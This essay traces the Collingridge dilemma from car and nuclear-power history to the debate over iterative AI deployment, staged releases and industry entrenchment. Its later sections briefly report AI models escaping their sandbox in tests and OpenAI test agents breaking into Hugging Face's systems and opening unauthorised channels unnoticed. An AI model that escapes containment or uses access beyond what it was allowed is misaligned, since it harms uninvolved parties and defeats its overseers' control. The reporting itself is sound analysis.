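# The Collingridge dilemma and the timing of society's adaptation to AI

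## What Collingridge argued

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem in governing technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, who worked at the Technology Policy Unit of the University of Aston in Birmingham, set out the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). It has since become a standard reference in technology assessment, the study of how new technologies are likely to affect society, and writers on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) now cite it too.

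Collingridge started from the question "can we control our technology", quoted in *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* (2019). He reasoned that to avoid harm, people must know that a technology has or will have harmful effects, and must be able to change it so that those effects do not occur. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people can change the technology but do not know what harm it will do, which is the information problem. Later, they know about the harm but can no longer easily change the technology, which is the control problem. In Collingridge's words, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

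Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers and governments could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have told them about smog, lead in petrol, the drain on oil reserves or the effects on social life. Decades later these effects were obvious, but hardly anyone could do much about them.

Collingridge never wrote the dilemma out as a formal argument, but the philosopher Marvin Croy did in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). Either a technology is at an early stage, when control is impossible because nobody knows what to change, or it is at a late stage, when control is not feasible because change is expensive and slow. The argument's obvious weakness is that it works only if there is no useful stage in between. Croy thought that many technologies, perhaps most, spend long periods in this middle stage, where people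 can predict some effects and still change some things. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, add that Collingridge was not very specific about what he meant by "early" and "late". *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes the dilemma as a crisp proposition about a murky reality, and some critics think it overstated.

### Risk and ignorance

The natural response to the information problem is to try to forecast better. Decision theory offers a method for this, in which the decision maker lists the possible states of the world, gives each one a probability p, works out the value v of each action in each state, and chooses the action with the largest sum of p × v. Theorists call this a decision under risk. The probabilities need not come from hard data, because in the Bayesian version they are degrees of belief, which the decision maker revises as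 evidence comes in. But the decision maker needs the list of possible states at the start.

Collingridge thought that people who make early choices about a technology do not have a full list of its possible outcomes. He called this deciding under ignorance. A planner in 1908, for example, could not have assigned any probability to harm from leaded petrol, because the additive would not be developed for more than a decade. The future of a technology, he wrote, depends on a whole bundle of unknown factors, and careful calculation cannot account for an outcome that nobody has thought of.

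Collingridge based this argument on a view of knowledge he took from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper was a fallibilist. He held that people can never prove their theories right and make progress by finding out where they are wrong. Collingridge applied this idea about science to policy. He criticized what he called the justificationist model, under which a decision is rational only if its makers can fully justify it beforehand. That model gives officials a strong incentive to play down what they do not know. Collingridge argued that if error is unavoidable, policymakers should expect it and make sure they can recover from it.

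Collingridge largely gave up on the information problem and focused on the problem of control. He argued that if people cannot know early what a technology will do, they should keep the ability to change it later. Most of his 1980 book is about what takes that ability away.

### The obstacles to control

The first obstacle is entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. The car needs filling stations, refineries and roads, and people choose where to live assuming they can drive to work. Liebert and Schmidt compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes constituencies that form around a technology and want it to continue. The debate also favors the existing arrangement, because anyone who proposes a change has to show that it is worth the upheaval, while opponents need only point out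 how expensive it would be.

Competition is a less obvious obstacle. Collingridge argued that it can reduce the number of alternatives, even though rivalry might be expected to increase it. When rival firms, countries or blocs of countries all believe the same technology is the future, they compete to perfect it and have little reason to explore a different one. A rival that stops to look for faults may fall behind.

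Collingridge also described what he called the hedging circle, using energy as his example. Planners assume high growth in demand, to be safe. They have only one kind of supply to meet it, typically large central power stations. They build the stations, consumers use more because supply is plentiful, and demand grows as the planners assumed.

Each step can look reasonable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country needs 50 gigawatts of electricity at its peak. In ten years it will need about 98 gigawatts if demand grows by 7 per cent a year, or about 67 if demand grows by 3 per cent. The planners do not know which growth rate is right, and they can only order stations that take most of a decade to build. If they plan for 67 gigawatts and the country needs 98, it will have blackouts for years. If they plan for 98 and it needs 67, they will have wasted money. Waste seems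 better than blackouts, so they order enough stations for 98. Because electricity is now abundant, households install electric heating and demand climbs to 85. The next generation of planners takes this climb as proof that demand grows fast.

The planners go wrong in comparing the two errors. A shortage looks so terrible only because they have assumed a form of supply that cannot respond to one, and that rigidity is why expanding the system seems the safe choice. With small stations that take two years to build, or a programme to insulate houses, an underestimate would be a nuisance and nobody would need to hedge against it on such a scale.

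Some real forecasts were as generous as these. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy*, the US Energy Information Administration expected the country to have 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, with almost 700 of them added after 1990. The country had 98 gigawatts in 2000, and its nuclear capacity had declined slightly over the decade. These figures are not Collingridge's, and they fit only half of his account. The forecast was wrong by a factor of twelve, which supports his distrust of forecasts. But most of the expected capacity was never built, so this forecast at least did not fulfil itself, and a hedging circle evidently needs somebody willing to keep paying for it.

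The fourth obstacle is the dogmatism of experts. Collingridge thought that experts on a technology tend to be too optimistic and too narrowly technical, and to serve the large organisations and governments that commission their work. He accepted that experts will disagree and saw nothing wrong with their acting as advocates, but he worried about settings where nobody could contradict them. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, a review of his work by Genus and Stirling (2018), lists the conditions he had in mind: only one side has the money for experts, official secrecy shields key facts from criticism, or a handful of people dominate a field of research.

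Collingridge called the last of these the "Kehoe" problem, after Robert Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s. Kehoe's findings came to determine the official threshold for safe exposure to lead, which was wrong. Collingridge knew the subject well, having supervised McEvoy's (1979) thesis at Aston on the removal of lead from petrol, which included a case study of the United States.

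The wider history of leaded petrol fits the control problem better than the information problem. The United States settled on leaded petrol in 1925. That same year, according to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson told a conference that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease, and predicted that the poisoning would come on gradually and insidiously. A competent scientist had foreseen the harm in outline when the country adopted leaded petrol, but nobody had evidence strong enough to overrule the authorities who disagreed.

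Some of that evidence took another half century. In a history of leaded petrol for the magazine Chemistry World, Mike Sutton describes how Herbert Needleman collected milk teeth from thousands of children. Children in streets with heavy traffic had up to five times as much lead as those in leafy suburbs, and the more exposed children scored four points lower on average in IQ tests. When the results began to appear in 1979, the Lead Industries Association appealed to Congress to abandon or delay legislation. By then the additive had acquired defenders, as one would expect from Collingridge's account of entrenchment.

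But leaded petrol had also become a problem for car makers. They had begun to fit catalytic converters, which burn up carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in the exhaust, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. Chemistry World's *The rise and fall of leaded petrol* describes how hard the fuel companies still fought to keep lead. The episode suggests that entrenchment doesn't always increase over time, because a new technology can depend on getting rid of an old one, which gives the new technology's makers a reason to push for the change.

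The last obstacle is scale, for which Collingridge used four indicators: a long lead time between decision and operation, large units, high capital intensity (most of the money is spent at the start), and dependence on special infrastructure. He applied them to prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes, the US space shuttle and, at greatest length, nuclear power, to which he devoted a book in 1983.

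Nuclear power scores badly on all four. A reactor takes so long to build that its owners may order several more before they learn how the first one performs. The units are large, so a country has few to learn from, and each mistake is a big one. The builders cannot recover the capital once they have spent it, so closing the plant saves only the running costs. Reactors also need facilities, such as uranium enrichment plants, that have little other use. Large units may well produce cheaper electricity if all goes to plan, but Collingridge argued that when the plan turns out to be mistaken, they make the response slow and the remedy very expensive.

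Collingridge concluded from the histories of nuclear power in Britain, the United States and France that technologies this inflexible do not deserve to be developed. He considered the breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it consumes, even more inflexible and wanted research on it to stop. It is unclear how far this argument could have persuaded anyone, since governments were drawn to nuclear power partly because of its size and central control.

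Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues later reached a similar view of large projects in *Big Is Fragile* (2016). Using data on 245 large dams, they argue that big capital investments are exposed to uncertainty out of proportion to their size, enough to outweigh the economies of scale. Like Collingridge, they prefer limiting damage to predicting its source. They consider an investment to have failed when its costs exceed its benefits. This financial test is narrower than Collingridge's question, since a dam can pay for itself and still be impossible to alter.

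### Measuring how easy a decision is to correct

If one cannot judge an early decision by its consequences, what is left to judge it by? Collingridge's answer was to ask what would happen if the decision turned out to be wrong. He called a decision corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage that they cannot soon undo. (Researchers on AI safety use the same word for an AI system's willingness to let people correct it, which is a different idea.)

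Several quantities go into this, and a simple sum shows how they fit together. The loss from a mistaken decision is roughly

monitoring cost + (harm per year × years until the remedy works) + control cost.

The years in the middle term cover both discovering the error and correcting it. Control cost is Collingridge's term for the cost of applying the remedy. A reactor programme involves many years and a huge control cost, while both are modest for a fleet of small generators. When planners cannot estimate the control cost in advance, Collingridge's rule of thumb was to prefer options with low fixed costs, because they leave less to write off.

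Collingridge did not use the term "control cost" quite consistently. Under the definition above, which Genus and Stirling report, a decision that is easy to control has a low control cost. But in a passage that Croy quotes, Collingridge says that controllability and corrigibility usually require *high* control costs. There he seems to mean the cost of staying flexible, which includes spare capacity, extra monitoring and lost economies of scale. The two ideas are compatible, since the point of spending more on flexibility at the outset is to reduce the cost when something goes wrong.

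A related measure is insensitivity to error. A decision is insensitive to error if people can find and fix a mistake quickly, and if the wrong choice would leave them only slightly worse off than the right one. For a household, choosing an electricity supplier on a monthly contract is much less sensitive to error than buying a house beside the route of a future motorway.

Collingridge also advised decision makers to keep their options open. A system of many small units is easier to change than one of a few large units, and a country with several energy technologies does not depend on any one of them. Croy objected that every decision closes some options and opens others, and that the number remaining is always practically infinite, so maximising it makes no sense. On this view, the aim should be to have more options that are desirable, and identifying those requires prediction.

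Controllability is a wider notion than corrigibility. As Genus and Stirling read Collingridge, corrigibility concerns how easily people can correct a particular error, while controllability concerns whether society can redirect the course of a technology, at what cost and how fast. An electricity company may be good at replacing faulty reactor valves while the country has no practical way to give up nuclear power. Collingridge himself used the terms more loosely, describing making easily corrected decisions, choosing controllable systems and keeping options open as equivalent ways of deciding under ignorance. The distinction still matters because a developer can correct many small faults in a product without making the public any better able to decide whether it wants the product at all.

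The most serious objection to this approach is that it still requires prediction. Croy argued that flexibility costs money, so deciding how much to pay for requires estimating how frequent and how severe mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Mistakes will happen, but they may be trivial. Speed is also sometimes worth more than flexibility, as in the search for a cure for AIDS.

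Suppose a rigid design is worth 100 if it proves right and −200 if it proves mistaken, while a flexible design is worth 80 if right and 60 if mistaken. If p is the chance of a mistake, the rigid design is worth 100 − 300p on average and the flexible one 80 − 20p. The flexible design is worth more on average when p is above 1 in 14, about 7 per cent. So Croy is right that one needs some idea of p and of the size of the losses.

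Collingridge replied that we can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. We can know, without forecasting electricity demand, that a reactor takes ten years to build. From this we can judge how flexible the reactor is, but not whether the flexibility is worth what we give up to get it, and on this point Croy's argument is stronger.

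But the concession weakens Collingridge's argument less than it may seem. People can choose the flexible design in the example without knowing what will go wrong, as long as they judge that the chance of a serious mistake is above 7 per cent. The record of similar technologies may well be enough for that judgement. Genus and Stirling find the same idea in Collingridge, that knowledge about a class of decisions can help people avoid big mistakes even when they know little about the particular case. Croy similarly suggested that when knowledge is very scarce, developers should pursue a varied set of designs and make sure that some of them are corrigible.

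### Trial and error

Collingridge's remedy for the dilemma was incremental trial and error. Decision-makers should make small changes, watch the results and correct mistakes, and more than one party should share in the decision. He took much of this from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, whose 1959 article on "muddling through" argued that governments do better with small steps from where they already are than with comprehensive plans. The steps can add up to a large change. Lindblom also argued that the people a policy is likely to affect, whom he called partisans, push back and adjust to one another as it unfolds, which catches mistakes that central planners would miss. Collingridge even held that trial and error needs disparate interest groups who share power, each with a veto.

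The size of the commitment explains Collingridge's hostility to nuclear power better than any worry about radiation does. Nobody can build a small part of a reactor, see how people respond and then adjust. Lindblom's incremental method fails when the smallest available step is enormous, so Collingridge's rule was to avoid decisions that people cannot take incrementally.

Genus and Stirling criticize Collingridge's remedy because he never said how to identify the affected parties before the effects are known, or how weak groups could stand up to strong ones. They also doubt that small steps suit a problem like climate change, which seems to need large, rapid changes. Giving every group a veto might stop a harmful technology, but it might just as easily stop efforts to repair the harm.

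Writers who cite Collingridge often leave out his remedy. Genus and Stirling reviewed the literature on responsible innovation, a research-policy movement to bring social concerns into science early, and found that it cites the dilemma far more than it engages with Collingridge's reasoning. Even authors who discuss corrigibility tend to miss that he drew on Lindblom and Popper. Recent work on AI varies in how much attention it gives the remedy. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) states the two halves of the dilemma and then moves on to the "pacing problem", the inability of law to keep up with technology. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable and wanted governance that adapts to new evidence. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) discusses the idea of flexible technology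 and warns that in practice it is often reduced to a periodic review.

An early AI system that is too weak to do much harm might supply the missing information about AI's effects while people can still act on it. But using that system might instead entrench AI and make it hard to control later.

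## The case that releasing weak AI early eases the dilemma

Some AI developers think they can ease the dilemma by releasing AI systems while they are still weak. People learn what AI does by using versions that cannot do much damage, and developers, firms and governments apply the lessons before stronger versions arrive. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and has made it a principle of its safety policy.

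Releasing weak AI early resembles Collingridge's own remedy. Its supporters accept that forecasts of a technology's effects are poor, and want to take small steps and correct mistakes along the way. A mistake with a weak system does little harm per year, and early use should shorten the time until a remedy works. But Collingridge wanted the affected groups to hold a veto, whereas an AI company usually decides for itself what to release.

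### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the claim that the effects of AI depend on how people use it. A developer can test in a laboratory whether a model will explain how to make a poison, but not whether pupils will stop learning to write essays, because that depends on pupils, teachers and exam boards. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from March 2025, therefore says that developers must test systems in the real world as well as in the laboratory. The economist Joshua Gans has modelled this kind of learning formally. Such learning works only if somebody who can act on harms is looking for them, and if the harms show up in ordinary use soon enough to inform the next release, rather than, say, a decade later.

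Supporters then argue that mistakes with weak systems do limited harm. This holds only if the developer can correctly predict before release that the system is weak, and if the total harm stays small. A fault that seriously hurts one user in a million will hurt ten people if ten million use the product, and a thousand if a billion do. Some harms from chatbots came to light only after the products were widely used.

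The lessons from one release should also improve the next, but only if the next system resembles the last. The faults of a program that answers questions may reveal little about one that works alone for days. OpenAI partly accepts this, describing insights from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's statement strong given its assumptions, but disagreed with several of them.

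A long series of small steps is also supposed to give institutions time, but that depends on the time between steps, and making the steps smaller does not lengthen it. If a parliament takes three years to pass a law and a developer releases a stronger model every six months, the law will arrive six models after the one that prompted it.

The rest of the argument is that waiting can make later progress more abrupt. Suppose developers stop building stronger models for a while, but chip makers keep improving their chips and producing more of them. When the developers start again, they can use all the computing power that has built up, so their first new model may be far stronger than the last one. This unused capacity is called an overhang. To take invented numbers, if the computing power available for training grows fourfold each year, a developer that trains a new model every year can use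 four times as much for each model as for the one before, while a developer that waits three years can use 64 times as much.

A similar gap can open between what a company has built and what the public has seen. If a company keeps its models private for three years while improving them, the public encounters three years of progress at once when they are released.

The overhang argument depends on chips or private models improving just as fast whether or not anyone releases AI. But successful products bring in revenue and investment that fund more chips and faster research, so early release may make the steps come sooner without making them smaller. Waiting can also help if people use the time to prepare, because a large jump may do less harm to a society with good defences. The overhang argument is therefore probably the weakest part of the case. The point about private models is stronger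 because it requires only that companies keep developing AI privately.

### What OpenAI expected to learn, and what it learned

OpenAI first tried something like this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The company worried that people would use it maliciously, so it released the model in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in February to about 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) says the intervals allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

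By August, OpenAI had learned from researchers at Cornell University that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. In November, OpenAI added that researchers at the Middlebury Institute could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI had also built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, and had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

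OpenAI did not consider 95 per cent accuracy good enough. It had estimated in August that a detector in real use would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. If a machine wrote 10,000 of a million posts, a detector that was right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 written by people. About five in six flags would be wrong.

These findings were useful, but few of them came from public use. Most came from OpenAI's own research and from partners, four of whom had access to the full model before its release, and OpenAI could have learned these things without publishing anything. The main finding from public use was that no misuse was visible, though OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. It also expected misuse to become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent. A year without visible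 misuse of a weak model was therefore poor evidence about whether people would misuse a stronger one.

Another difficulty is that developers who compare each model only with its predecessor may find every step small, even if the steps add up to a large change. OpenAI became more inclined to release its largest model because readers rated its text only slightly more credible than that of a model already public. On a ten-point scale, they gave the largest model 6.91, the next largest 6.72 and the one below that 6.07.

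Staged release also depends on other people's restraint. By August 2019, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. When Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, somebody leaked the model 12 days after the first stage began. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) observes that the research meant to happen between stages takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

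Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, turned the practice into a general plan in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that is generally smarter than humans. Altman wanted to release less powerful versions first, so that humanity would have more than one chance to get AGI right. He expected the world to learn what AI systems should be allowed to do, how to combat bias and how to deal with lost jobs, and he wanted people to decide what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". He noted that most expert predictions had been wrong, which made it hard to plan in a vacuum.

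Altman used the overhang argument too. Many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to come soon and then develop slowly, partly because an early start would leave less unused computing power. His later efforts to raise money for chip factories are hard to reconcile with this concern. He also promised that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if release came to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious people or speeding up an unsafe race. But he did not say what evidence would show this.

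In its 2025 statement, OpenAI explained the theory behind the plan. It wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, and so had treated GPT-2 with more caution than the model's abilities warranted. It now saw AGI as one point in a continuous series of systems, and thought the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. The company thought disagreement between these two views explained why some people had seen ChatGPT's release as a setback for safety and others as a chance to learn.

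Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company was rewriting its history. He thought the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, and the record supports him, since OpenAI released the model in stages and published what it learned at each one. He also thought the statement favoured releasing models unless the company had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That standard would be hard to meet early in a technology's life, when people lack such evidence. OpenAI did leave room for caution, writing that it might restrict risky models to trusted users or release only tools that the AI had developed.

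A year later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gave a better example. It describes a model trained to work on long tasks and released to a limited number of people inside the company. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that this reinforced the value of iterative deployment. The episode shows that use can reveal problems that tests miss, and that a developer can act on them quickly. But the users were all inside OpenAI, so the episode is evidence for a small trial, not for early release to the public.

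### Using the interval before a capability spreads

Another version of the argument is less about what developers learn than about what everyone else does with the time. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking as given what the capability is and how far it has spread. They contrast this with changing the AI itself, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. They expect such changes to become less effective as more people can afford to build a given model. The computing needed to train GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

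Bernardi and colleagues classify adaptations by where they interrupt the harm. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a weapons maker's staff, hoping to steal its secrets. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' names and contact details (avoidance). It can train staff to spot the emails, so that fewer attacks succeed (defence). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a successful theft does less damage (remedy). Society has to keep assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. The paper recommends staged release because it gives society more time to do this.

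Time alone may not be enough for society to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. People also need to agree on what the problem is, and somebody must have the money, skill and authority to respond.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between an AI ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She introduced the term in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer exists because training the best model in the world costs more every year, while matching a given level of performance gets much cheaper. The first developer to build a model that could help a novice attack a power grid will need a huge computing cluster, but a couple of years later the same ability may run on a laptop. Toner therefore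 thinks that trying to permanently prevent the spread of such an ability is futile and dangerous to freedom, and that defenders should instead use the buffer to adapt.

People can lengthen the buffer by forecasting a dangerous ability earlier, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons, or by delaying the ability's spread for a while. Toner approves of the lag between the best private models and openly available ones. During the buffer, governments might stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or help operators of power and water systems rework their security. Toner warns that fast progress could make the buffer too short, and doubts that adaptation would help much if people lost control of AI systems.

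Toner's argument supports early public release less than it might appear to. A buffer requires that people know what a new model can do before attackers can use it. Releasing the model to everyone helps people learn what it can do, but it also lets attackers use it.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to create such a buffer on purpose. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software, and the company feared it would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely, as Nolan (2026) reported. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix the flaws before attackers had similar models. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation,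 and more than 40 other organisations got access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

The partners found flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic separately scanned open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. This was partly because little time had passed, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Meanwhile, companies had used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to these companies fixing their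 own code. The lack of people to fix flaws was a bigger obstacle than any lack of information.

The same update gives reason to doubt that the steps between models are small. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had been warning of the trend for some time, so it was visible in weaker models, but anyone who judged by Opus 4.6 would have underestimated the next step.

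Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would get access. The company expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5. Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026) says this came two months after the company withheld Mythos Preview. Later in June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the company understood that officials believed they had learned of a way around the safeguards.

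The suspension did not last, and by November Anthropic was releasing a successor, Mythos 5.2. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the new model was better at finding flaws and, in controlled tests, less likely to escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

The buffer turned out to be short. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, was published roughly five months after Anthropic's April announcement. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that it reached the level of Mythos Preview. The research group Epoch AI then tested GLM-5.3 on a weakness in how software is repaired. Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Lee (2026),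 in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

Many serious software flaws came to light in October. The worst was in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. It let an attacker take over any site running an unpatched version. According to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), researchers found the flaw with an OpenAI model and planned to distribute the fix before announcing it, but the flaw became public more than six hours early.

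It is hard to tell how much the restricted release achieved. Shortly before this wave, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open to everyone in April, because little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3 appeared. By the end of October he was less sure. His comparison was also imperfect, because defenders had already spent months repairing software with Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 arrived. That head start may explain why so little changed, or the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic feared.

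### Profit and consent

Critics object that a company profits from the release it calls an experiment, so it has reasons to start early, interpret unclear results favourably and avoid stopping. Altman replied in a 2023 essay that OpenAI capped its investors' returns and that a nonprofit controlled the company, and he favoured independent audits before new releases. OpenAI has since given up the cap, although the nonprofit kept control. Supporters can reply that a company loses money and reputation when its product fails, and that findings about harm are no less true because the company earned money while gathering them.

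Those replies are a better defense of the evidence than of the company's right to judge it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access in a staged release. Outside auditors could then publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. Such a board would meet the objection more directly than a limit on profits, because it would take part of the decision away from the seller.

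The public also never agreed to take part. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) argue in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* that with steam boilers and social media, the benefits went to those who moved first, while the harms fell on people with little say. They also discuss an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had not volunteered for the test. The agents had first opened unauthorised channels in May, but OpenAI did not notice until mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach.

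In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel starts from the Collingridge dilemma and proposes treating the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment. He lists 16 conditions for judging whether such an experiment is acceptable. Some concern safe learning. There must be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, and the experimenters must monitor the effects, contain the risks, scale up deliberately, and be able and willing to stop. Others concern fairness, including extra protection for vulnerable people and compensation for irreversible harm.

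Van de Poel asks that the people affected by the experiment be informed about it and be able to influence it and withdraw from it, and that a democratically legitimate body approve it. He does not require consent from every individual, which would be impossible to get for a technology that also affects people who never use it.

By these standards, the release of GPT-2 did well on increasing the scale deliberately but badly on the ability to stop, because OpenAI could not recall copies that people had downloaded. Anthropic kept its models on servers it controlled, and the suspension in June showed that it could switch them off abruptly. But the US government intervened in that case only after the release, so the intervention did not amount to prior approval. People's ability to withdraw is also limited, because those who refuse to use a chatbot can still receive fraudulent emails that someone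 else writes with it.

On the question of consent, supporters of early release can reasonably say that the alternative may be worse. If companies develop powerful AI in private, the public has even less say, and Altman presented gradual release as a way for people to decide collectively what they want. This is a better argument against secrecy than for releasing products to everyone, because much of what OpenAI learned from GPT-2 and from its long-running model came from small groups. Under van de Poel's condition that there be no other way to learn, wide release would be allowed only for studying effects that appear at that scale, such as changes in schools or the job market. He also asks experimenters to avoid locking society in to the technology, which becomes harder as more people use it, even if the model is weak.

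## The case that AI products become entrenched before the lessons arrive

As people use AI, they learn about its effects and also come to depend on it. The opposing view is that this dependence grows too fast for anyone to act on the lessons. A weak model may do little direct harm, but it can still lead to habits, contracts and lobbies that will protect its stronger successors. If so, early release helps people discover the harm sooner but also makes AI harder to control.

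### A race between learning and lobbying

Stanford political economist Steven Callander makes the political version of this argument in his chapter *Regulating AI* (2025). For an established technology, he thinks policymakers can simply impose the best rules before the industry is strong enough to resist them. With AI, nobody yet knows what the best rules are, and by the time policymakers find out, the industry may be able to block them. Callander therefore describes regulation as a race between policymakers learning and the industry becoming an interest group.

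Callander, like OpenAI, thinks that most of the learning about harms comes from real use, and he follows Gans in assuming that its rate depends on how fast the industry grows. He adds that growth also brings the industry political power, which it can use to stop policymakers from intervening. There would be no race between learning and entrenchment if researchers could discover the harms in a laboratory, because the government could hold the industry back until they had finished.

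Gans studied two cases, one in which society can reverse its adoption of AI and one in which it cannot. In Callander's account, the ability to reverse adoption starts high and falls as the industry grows. A government could therefore discover a danger before it did much damage and still lack the votes to act. Asking AI companies for early warning may not help much either. Callander cites his work with Li (2024), in which the companies know more about possible harms than the policymaker. Because they hope to profit from AI, the policymaker has trouble getting them to reveal what they know, and more competition between them makes this harder.

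Callander's chapter contains no equations, but an example with invented numbers shows why the speed of growth matters. Suppose a harm becomes clear after 50 million user-years (one user-year is one person using the product for a year), and the industry can block any law once it has 64 million users. It has one million in its first year. If that number doubles every year, total use reaches 63 million user-years by the end of the sixth year, and the industry reaches 64 million users in the seventh, so the government gets its evidence just in time. If the number quadruples every year, the industry reaches 64 million users in the fourth year, after only 21 million user-years. Faster growth makes the harm clear two years sooner, but by then the industry can already block a law.

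Callander's view of political power comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who advised looking at the weight of the interest groups on each side of an issue and paying less attention to opinion polls. Politicians want votes. They can ignore people who have not heard of an issue, or who would not change their vote over it, but they listen to a group that can deliver votes. How many votes an organised industry can deliver depends on four things:

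- **Numbers:** how many voters work in the industry or elsewhere in its value chain.
- **Message:** how much sympathy the public has for the industry.
- **Money:** what it can spend, for example on campaign donations.
- **Coverage:** where its voters live, given the electoral system. Ten thousand jobs spread over fifty closely fought districts may count for more than the same jobs in one safe city.

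An industry's political influence tends to grow with its success in the market, but not in proportion to it. The US elections of November 2026 suggest that AI companies have plenty of money but lack a message that wins over voters. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two networks of AI super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns) put $50.7 million into the primaries, then mostly avoided contested races as the public turned against data centres and worried about jobs. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) reports that in competitive races, most of the combined money from crypto and AI super PACs backed losing candidates. The two AI networks also opposed each other, and the one with donors from Anthropic says it wants tighter regulation than its rival does.

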